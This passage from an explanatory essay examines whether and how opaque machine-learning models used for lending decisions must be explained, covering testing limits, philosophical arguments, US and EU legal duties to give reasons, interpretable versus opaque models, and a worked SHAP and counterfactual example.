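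Rare cases are difficult because they hardly affect the overall score. Suppose the bank tests its model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 20 had recently arrived from abroad. If the model was wrong about all 20, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The bank could report the results for newcomers separately, but even 20 correct predictions out of 20 would be weak evidence, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of almost 14%. And the bank can check only the groups it has thought of. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, a case that testers would probably not have thought to test.

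Test results also depend on the conditions during testing. If the bank expands into a farming region, or a recession changes which borrowers lose their jobs, last year's results may no longer apply. The bank can monitor the model, but borrowers may take months or years to default, and by then the bank will have made many more decisions. An explanation, if accurate, might reveal earlier that the model depends on something that has changed.

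### Whether humans meet the same standard

A loan officer's brain is opaque too, and her account of her decision may be wrong. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that human decisions are often far from transparent, and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill opposes their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarising it as the claim that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent.

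People may well overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who suggest that this is why people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges or doctors. That would explain the double standard, but it would not show that the standard for machines is too high. If judges and algorithms are equally opaque, one could just as well conclude that both kinds of decision need better explanations.

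There are also good reasons to treat machines differently. When a device fails because of a technical detail, people need to know how it was designed to understand the failure. People usually understand one another through beliefs and aims, but that kind of explanation would not reveal a programming error. Humans may also have a right to privacy that protects their minds from intrusive examination, which a scoring model does not have. Finally, a fault in a bank's model can affect everyone who applies for a loan, while a prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants she sees.

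Even an imperfect human explanation has some use. Buijsman points out that others can assess the reasons people give and decide whether to agree. If the officer cites the newcomer's debts as her reason for refusing, her manager can look at the debts and ask why she approved someone else who owed more. She may be hiding her real motive, but her manager can still check the reason she gave, whereas the bank's score alone gives him nothing comparable to check.

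### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins argues against the principle that AI should be explainable. He thinks the duty to explain depends on the decision and its possible harm, so imposing that duty on a kind of technology makes no sense. A bank's fraud detector, for example, may lock a customer's card until she confirms that a payment was hers. A false alarm is annoying, but she can correct it herself, so Robbins sees no need for the detector to explain it. The bank only needs to know that the detector works better than the alternatives.

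Robbins makes the same argument about a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He claims that the system cannot cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the operator is no worse off than she would have been without it. This is true only if she listens as carefully as before. If she starts to assume that no alert means no cardiac arrest, she may miss a case she would otherwise have caught.

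Refusing a loan is different, and here Robbins is much stricter than the other critics. He thinks nobody should use machine learning for a decision that requires an explanation, and that explainable AI does not solve the problem. He argues that people can judge whether a model's reasons were acceptable only if they already know which reasons are acceptable, and in that case they can write those reasons down as rules and do without machine learning. On this view the bank could still automate its refusals, but only with rules that people had written.

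Buijsman replies that people can often recognise a good reason without being able to write a complete set of rules. They can tell whether somebody has identified a cat correctly or is driving well, but struggle to explain how they know. Likewise, a loan officer can see that a model should not mark someone down for moving to a better job, even if she could not say exactly how much each fact about a borrower should count. This reply seems right, so explanations of machine learning can be useful for serious decisions.

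Robbins also disagrees with Vredenburgh about who should receive the explanation. He thinks its main purpose is to give a human control over the decision, so it should go to the person using the system. A loan applicant who learns that her debts are too high for her income may not know whether the bank's limit is reasonable, whereas a loan officer should. But this is a reason to tell the applicant more, such as the usual limit, as well as to inform the officer.

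### An accurate model can still lead to worse decisions

The most direct challenge to the case for testing accepts that results are what matter. In 2026 Buijsman argued that a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Suppose the bank's model is right about 90 applicants out of 100, and the officer makes the final decision. If she follows it in 85% of the cases where it is right and overrules it in half of those where it is wrong, she will decide correctly about 81 or 82 applicants. An officer who gets 83 right by herself would do slightly worse with the model's help. The example is invented, but people do ignore good advice and follow bad advice. In one experiment, professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate system.

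Buijsman expects explanations to help because they give people a way to check the advice. If the officer can see that the model relied on sensible facts in a sensible way, she has a reason to accept a score that surprises her. She is also less likely to stop paying attention if checking takes less effort.

He adds that an institution gets better results over time if it can correct its mistakes, which is harder when applicants do not know the reasoning they would have to challenge. To get around this, Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose letting people suggest a different decision rule and test it against the system's. Buijsman doubts that this would work well for an opaque model, because nobody knows the exact boundary between the applications it approves and those it refuses. A rival rule might approve the applicant, but it would be hard to say what was wrong with the original or why the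 bank should switch.

Developers face a similar problem when they try to stop a mistake from happening again. Sometimes they can guess the cause from the pattern of errors, as with the moon and the traffic light. For subtler mistakes, an explanation might show them what to fix. Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to change a model's behaviour except retrain it on more or different data.

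The evidence for Buijsman's argument is also incomplete. In most experiments, explanations from current tools have done little to improve people's decisions. Buijsman responds that the participants did not understand the systems any better either, so the experiments do not show what a real explanation would achieve. He may be right, but then a bank cannot use his argument to justify just any explanation tool. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, is more optimistic and argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together.

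Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, despite the problems of relying on it and correcting it, then its results are no argument against using it. The bank can investigate whether its model meets this condition. It should compare its whole lending process with and without the model, including the officers' decisions, the appeals and the mistakes it later corrects. If the process with the opaque model does better, the remaining objections are about contesting decisions, answering for them and exercising power legitimately.

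### Giving the model a different job

Buijsman recommends that institutions avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, such as a score that amounts to a refusal, rather than wait until they can explain every model. The sepsis system suggests tests and leaves the diagnosis to doctors, so it avoids this problem as long as the doctors keep the skill to judge which tests a patient needs.

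He also describes a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists examine each scan. In the trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined it independently, and if either flagged possible cancer, the woman had further tests. This saved a lot of work and found more cancers. If the system alone raised the alarm, people might not be able to tell what in the scan had triggered it, and Buijsman acknowledges that a false alarm can be costly. But the diagnosis did not depend on the system, because the further tests could settle whether the woman had cancer.

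The bank could give its model a similar job. The model could suggest which missing document would be most informative instead of scoring the newcomer from abroad, and the officer could then ask for the newcomer's foreign repayment records. If the officer refused the loan, she could explain why by citing those records and the bank's lending policy. But while a further test can often show whether a patient has cancer, no document can show whether a borrower will repay. The officer would still have to make her own prediction, which might be worse than the model's.

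## Find out where the law already requires reasons

A bank that refuses applicants based on an opaque score may already be breaking the law, whatever its moral duties. The United States and the European Union both require reasons for some decisions, and a lender that cannot give those reasons cannot lawfully leave the decisions to its model. The duty depends on the type of decision, where the institution operates and, especially in Europe, how much of the decision it automates.

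### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Since 1976 it has also required them to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

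The lender's reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It cannot simply cite its internal policy or tell the applicant that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, it must name factors it actually considered and may not leave out a principal one, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would find it odd. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

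The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The newcomer from abroad would learn that her credit history was the problem, but not how long a history the bank wants.

The commentary also describes two ways to pick the principal reasons from a scorecard. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 12 points for her debts and 5 for her credit history. If people who only just pass average 30 and 20, she is 18 points short on debts and 15 short on history, so debt comes first. If all applicants average 24 and 22, the gaps are 12 and 17, so history comes first. The lender may lawfully use either order, and if it lists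 only four reasons from a scorecard with ten factors, the choice of comparison could decide which factors she hears about.

A neural network does not assign separate points for debts, so the bank needs another method. The commentary allows any method that gives substantially similar results, but includes no way to judge similarity when a model has no points to compare.

Human decisions fall under the same duty. If a loan officer refuses an application on her own judgement, the reasons must come from the facts she reviewed. If the model's score does not settle the application and the officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer. A US lender that automatically approved easy cases and left the harder ones to employees, like Buijsman's health insurer, would probably still have to tell refused applicants which scored factors prevented automatic approval.

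Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers more institutions but requires less. It applies to anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, as the CFPB noted in the Federal Register (2024). Under the act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, which may not be why the lender refused credit, so the CFPB does not accept them in place of the reasons ECOA requires.

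### Whether the guidance on complex models still stands

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) concludes that the law does not permit a lender to use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. For credit, this is the strong form of the claim that explanations are a precondition for deployment. The CFPB adds that a lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own methods. In a note, it warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

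In a second circular, the CFPB said that ticking the nearest reason on its sample form is not enough if that isn't the lender's real reason. In its example, a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of how she spends. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general, and the lender would have to say which spending counted against her.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with other guidance, on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, so neither is in force. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB did not question the content of any of the withdrawn documents, as the National Consumer Law Center points out in its summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The withdrawal may not be final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

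A bank would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission. The statute and regulation that the circulars interpreted remain in force, and neither contains an exception for complicated models. The withdrawal ended the regulator's public commitment to that interpretation and removed the clearest official warning about post-hoc methods, but a court could still reach the same conclusion from the text of the law.

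The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, but its official commentary in force since then, *Comment for 1002.9*, keeps the requirements for reasons. The amendment removed liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as intentional proxies for characteristics such as race. Comparing groups, as Krishnan recommends, can therefore still reveal a problem, but it no longer establishes a violation of Regulation B by itself.

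### Colorado and California

Several states are extending such duties beyond credit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's broader AI law of 2024. From January 1, 2027, it applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A company that makes an adverse decision with such a tool must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The person affected can have factual errors in her data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though the company must offer reconsideration only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the tool's output.

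The act does not expressly require the company to tell the person its reasons. The Colorado Department of Law added that requirement in an August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under the draft, a company had to give its principal reasons specifically. "Credit score and length of employment" was specific enough, but a reference to company policy was not. If the company had relied on an inference, such as the person's socioeconomic status inferred from her job history and address, it had to disclose the inference and the data behind it. It also had to tell her any risk score it had used.

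The draft also came close to the strong precondition claim. A company that could not accurately explain its principal reasons would not comply, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes how the department revised the draft in October after more than sixty comments. The department adopted final rules on November 19, so companies need to check the adopted wording before they rely on the August examples.

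Enforcement may take longer because the AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the act, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The act gives individuals no right to sue, so a refused applicant would depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

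California's rules cover fewer systems, only those that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Businesses already using such systems must comply by January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*, businesses must describe a system's logic before using the system, let people opt out, and answer requests about how they used it in a particular person's case.

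### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, and lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

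Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have largely settled the argument. The first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), concerned a woman in Germany who had been refused a loan. The credit agency SCHUFA had given the lender her score but would not tell her which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have avoided the duty to explain because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

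The same reasoning probably applies to a bank that builds its own model and has loan officers pass on the results. If an officer actually assesses the application herself, Article 22 may not apply, and the applicant has a much weaker claim to information about the model's logic.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court decided what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, nor would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

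That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation and is more detailed than Regulation B's list of factors. But a US lender must send its reasons, or an offer to provide them, to everyone it refuses, whereas a European applicant who wants this much detail under Article 15 has to ask for it. The bank then normally has a month to reply.

For many loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to a clear explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. It also gives them a right to have the decision reviewed. Member states had to apply the directive from November 20, 2026. It excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, and consumers exercise their rights under national laws, which may differ in detail.

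### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of them, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for a bank using it to interpret its output and use that output properly. Article 86 lets the person subject to a decision based on the system's output ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. She can do so if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

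Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human makes the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so borrowers covered by the directive will rarely need it. It matters more to mortgage applicants and to people rejected by an employer or university after a person has considered the score.

The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin on August 2, 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Many guides still give the old date. The delay also applies to Article 13, but it may not apply to Article 86. The Commission drafted it to cover three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the duties of their developers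 and users. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording it has applied since August 2026.

A bank asked to explain a credit decision could argue that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that Article 6, which makes credit models high-risk, does not yet apply. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The applicant's reading fits the text a little better, because lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 by name. But until December 2027 the bank may lack the information that Article 13 requires the developer to provide. The cautious course is to answer requests for an explanation now, without assuming that a court would enforce them.

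### Trade secrets

SCHUFA withheld its weightings as trade secrets, and a bank that has paid for a better model than its competitors' may want to do the same. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also held that national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

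Colorado's act is more lenient toward companies. It does not require them to disclose trade secrets, but they must tell the person when they withhold something. A developer may withhold information from the bank in the same way. The August draft narrowed this permission by requiring the developer to cite its legal authority and still give the bank enough information to meet its own duties.

Regulation B has no secrecy exception to its requirement to give reasons. It hardly needs one, because lenders do not have to disclose weights or thresholds, and a competitor learns little from a letter that mentions someone's debts. Secrecy and explanation conflict more in Europe, where telling many applicants exactly what would have changed their results could gradually reveal the model. Even so, a bank can usually explain one refusal without publishing its formula, which the Court does not regard as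 a good explanation.

### What the bank could write

Suppose the model puts the applicant's risk of default at 9% and the bank refuses anyone above 6%. Her debt payments take 46% of her income, and her credit history is 14 months long. The table gives the explanatory part of each letter. No regulator has approved the wording. A US notice would also have to name the lender, summarise the law against discrimination and identify the agency that enforces it.

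| Rule | Probably acceptable | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | "We refused your application because of your debt payments relative to income and the length of your credit history." | "Your score did not meet our lending standards." |
| Colorado, on the August draft | "We refused your loan. An automated system put your risk of default at 9 out of 100, and we refuse above 6. No employee reviewed this. The main reasons were your debt payments relative to income and your 14-month credit history, taken from your application and credit report. Follow this link to learn about the system, correct your data or ask for a person to reconsider." | "An automated system contributed to this decision, in line with our internal policies." |
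| GDPR Article 15, on request | "Our system estimates risk from your income, debts, credit history and time in your job. Your high debt payments and short history raised the estimate to 9%, and we refuse above 6%. With monthly debt payments of €700 instead of €1,150, and nothing else changed, we would have approved the loan." | A file containing every weight in the network |
| AI Act Article 86, where an officer decided | "Our system placed you above our risk limit, so your application went to a loan officer, who could have approved it. She refused because debt payments take 46% of your income and you have no permanent contract." | "A loan officer made the final decision." |

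The first rejected letter fails because Regulation B specifically rules out a failed score as a reason. The last may be true, but it fails because it conceals the system's role.

Any of the acceptable letters could also be false. If the bank's software gave debt as a reason when the model's decision depended on something else, neither the applicant nor an official could tell from reading the letter. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* refers to the principles actually applied, so a false letter breaks the law. Someone has to compare the letter with the model, however, to find out whether it is false.

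### What the law leaves alone

These duties cover decisions about people in a few important areas. Colorado's act excludes fraud prevention, advertising, content moderation and low-stakes decisions, roughly the cases in which Robbins sees no need for reasons. The state's Department of Law also interprets the act as not applying to state and local governments, although Lazar's argument is strongest for government. Constitutional law may fill some of that gap. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had denied them due process by evaluating them with secret software whose scores they could not check.

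Most uses of general-purpose models, such as large language models, fall outside these rules. If someone asks a chatbot whether she should take a job, the law doesn't require anyone to explain its answer. Colorado exempts chat tools if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them and summarise the training data, but not to explain particular answers. In the US, six developers of the most advanced models signed a White House accord in September 2026. Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers safety controls, outside evaluation and board oversight.

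But once a bank uses a language model to score applicants, ECOA requires it to give the real reasons for each refusal, as it would with a scorecard. The bank has to find those reasons in a much larger and less predictable system.

Research faces even fewer requirements. Colorado's definition of a developer excludes anyone who builds and uses a system solely for research and makes no consequential decisions with it. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. It also exempts most research and testing before a product is released, but not tests in real-world conditions. The GDPR still governs the personal data that researchers use, but its rules on automated decisions apply only when somebody makes such a decision about a person. A laboratory may therefore train a credit model that nobody can explain and publish the results, but a bank that used the same model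 to refuse an applicant would have to give her reasons.

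## Choose a kind of explanation and test whether it is true of the model

A bank that wants its refusal letters to be accurate can use an interpretable model or add post-hoc explanations to an opaque one. The reasons it takes from an interpretable model are faithful, meaning that they match what produced the output, but a post-hoc explanation may not be. Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations fit any decision while only one matches the process behind it, and that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is the one that matches.

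### The case for a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should avoid post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high. She mainly criticizes explanations that are second models built to imitate the first. If the imitation were perfect, a bank could discard the original and use the imitation. If it is imperfect, and right about only 90% of applicants, the bank does not know which 10% it gets wrong, so it cannot fully trust any of the explanations.

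A model that closely imitates another model's results may use different factors to reach them. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, the US bail program, and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a program that used only those two factors could have produced the same pattern. Her reply shows that ProPublica could not learn whether COMPAS depended on race from a model that only predicted its scores. It does not show that COMPAS treats Black defendants fairly, which would require comparing outcomes.

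Complicated models also cause practical problems. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

On data from one Florida county, a machine-learning algorithm found three rules that did about as well as COMPAS. They predict a new arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Anyone can see that these rules treat young men and young women differently, and can object to it. The algorithm finds such rules by minimising

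share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a fourth rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases.

A readable model can also be long. Rudin describes a lending model made of many short rules, such as "refuse if the credit history is too short and at least one past account went badly". Even if there were hundreds of rules, the bank would need to show an applicant only the rules that applied to her. It should show her all of those, or she may fix one problem and be refused again for another.

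Rudin goes too far in claiming that explanations of opaque models must be wrong. This is true of explanations that imitate the model, but the bank can say something true about one part of a model's behaviour without imitating the rest, as Buijsman argued about the effect of a smaller debt. Rudin's stronger point is that the bank has little reason to settle for partial truths if a readable model predicts just as well, so most of her case depends on whether such a model exists.

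### What readability costs in accuracy

Scorecards based on logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, became the lending industry's default by the 1990s. They remain the default in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). The main alternative is boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees. They often predict better but give the bank no table of points to show a regulator. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly pair such models with SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method.

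Additive models lie between the two. They calculate

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(credit history) + …

where each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data. A scorecard is a simple case, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains, but the curves can also bend, so that an extra €100 of debt costs more points at some levels than at others. The best-known modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine, developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that it gives an exact explanation of each prediction, because the prediction is the sum of the contributions. A loan officer could look up her applicant's debt on the curve and read off how many points it cost. With hundreds of curves she would soon be lost, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) accordingly calls these models highly interpretable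 only if they are simple enough.

Rudin thinks there is no real trade-off between accuracy and readability for structured data, the kind that fits in a table with meaningful columns. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that readable models performed no worse than opaque ones on the data. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and correcting the data improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

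Other researchers have found much the same. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the newer additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes those results as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

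But the opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 real-world tasks, found that the best neural networks match or beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized tabular datasets. Some of these networks are foundation models, which are trained on many datasets and need no further training for a new one. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one of them, TabICLv2, with older models on four collections of datasets. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

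| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (readable) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, opaque) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model, opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The Explainable Boosting Machine roughly ties with boosted trees on two collections and trails them by one to two percentage points on the others. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. A two-point gap is not trivial, since it would mean 200 more wrong predictions among 10,000 applicants. However, Eisenberg and colleagues trained each model on at most 1,600 past cases, far fewer than a large lender has, and few of the datasets concern lending.

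Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one of them, logistic regression scored 0.70 and the best opaque model 0.72. On another, the scores were 0.36 and 0.97, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.93. A bank that tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have greatly overestimated how much performance it would lose by using a readable model.

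Rudin offers a hypothesis for why good readable models are so often available. Limited data is usually not enough to identify one best model, so many different models fit it almost equally well. If this group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Even if she is right, finding the simple model may still take a long time. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took much longer to train. For classification, which means sorting cases into groups such as "will repay" and "will default", they found no method that was consistently best and no reliable way to predict which would perform best.

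The bank therefore has to make the comparison itself, by building a scorecard, an additive model and the best opaque model it can, and testing all of them on the same unseen applicants. Rudin proposes two rules that would make something like this compulsory. The stronger rule would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. The weaker rule would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Even the weaker rule would be useful, because a regulator could see how much accuracy the bank gained by using an opaque model. Someone would have to check that the bank had seriously tried to build a good readable model, since Rudin complains that researchers often tune their own methods carefully and competing methods badly.

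### Where readable models do not yet reach

A short list of pixels would not make an image model readable, because a single pixel in an X-ray, unlike a column in a loan application, means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. Such a network identifies a sparrow by comparing its head, throat and feathers with those of known sparrows and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. The comparison is part of the calculation, but the network also learns what counts as similar, so a viewer may think that it matched the colour of two throats when it matched their texture.

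Large language models and other very large networks are harder to interpret. Bryon Aragam, a researcher quoted by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, says people can build interpretability into even the largest neural networks from the start. His team also adds a small module to an existing model, with a few adjustable settings that correspond to concepts people recognise. The module could help someone control the model's output, but it would not make the model's billions of numbers easier to trace.

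Developers also call some systems interpretable when only the last step is. Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, trails TabICLv2 by only 0.3 to 1.6 points on the four collections. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find similar past cases, then fits a simple weighted sum to them. A bank could truthfully report how much each input added to the sum. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these contributions do not show how an input affected the choice of similar cases or the weights. Even with a weight of zero, the applicant's postcode could have changed her result by changing which past cases the system compared with hers. Before accepting that a system is interpretable, the bank should ask which steps the explanation covers.

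### Dividing a score among the inputs

If the bank keeps its opaque model, it can use a post-hoc method to explain the model's decisions. The most common is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. One widely used technique, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of an application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only for applications similar to the original.

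SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It measures how much the model's expected score changes when each fact about the applicant is added. The change can depend on the order in which the facts are added, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

The following figures are invented. The bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The average applicant scores 50, and our applicant scores 40. To find out what the model would predict from her debt alone, the software keeps her debt, fills in other applicants' incomes one after another, and averages the scores.

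- With only her income known, the average is 60.
- With only her debt known, the average is 35.
- With both known, the score is 40.

Income raises the score from 50 to 60 if it comes first and from 35 to 40 if it comes second, so its share is the average of 10 and 5, or +7.5. Debt lowers the score by 15 if it comes first and by 20 if it comes second, so its share is −17.5. The two shares add up to −10, the difference between the applicant's score of 40 and the average score of 50. The letter would name her debt, and her income would appear to have helped.

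But the software filled in incomes from all applicants, including people who could never have borrowed as much as she did. It could instead use the incomes of people with debts similar to hers, who tend to earn more because lenders do not usually lend large sums to people on low incomes. Suppose the average for "debt alone" then rises from 35 to 55, and the average for "income alone" stays at 60.

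| | Missing income taken from all applicants | Missing income taken from people with similar debt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 50 | 50 |
| Income alone | 60 | 60 |
| Debt alone | 35 | 55 |
| Both known | 40 | 40 |
| Income's share | (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = **+7.5** | (10 − 15) ÷ 2 = **−2.5** |
| Debt's share | (−15 − 20) ÷ 2 = **−17.5** | (5 − 20) ÷ 2 = **−7.5** |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

The model, the applicant and her score are the same, but now her income counts against her. Both calculations are correct. Her income helps her when she is compared with applicants in general, but hurts her when she is compared with people who owe as much as she does. "Your income lowered your score" is incomplete unless the bank says who it compared her with.

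Neither comparison is best for every purpose. Filling in incomes from all applicants tests the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a very large debt and a very small income, and its scores there may mean little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies showing that the alternative can give a large share to an input the model does not use at all. If postcode tracked income, for example, the method could attribute a refusal to postcode even though the model did not use it. That is a serious defect for a US refusal letter, which must name factors the lender actually considered. The bank should choose the comparison before it sees the results, since otherwise it could pick whichever reasons suited it.

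With two inputs there are four combinations to calculate, but with 20 there are more than a million, so the software estimates the shares from a sample. Sampling adds some random error and can take a long time. When Eisenberg and colleagues used a common version of SHAP to explain their model, each case took about 54 seconds.

### Saying what would have changed the decision

For a counterfactual explanation, the bank has to find changes that would have reversed its decision. Suppose it approves applicants who score at least 55. Our applicant earns €2,500 a month, pays €1,150 a month towards her debts and has a credit history of 14 months. The bank changes these figures, runs the model again, and finds that each of the following changes would have given her a score of exactly 55. These figures are invented too.

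- She pays €700 a month towards her debts.
- She earns €3,400 a month.
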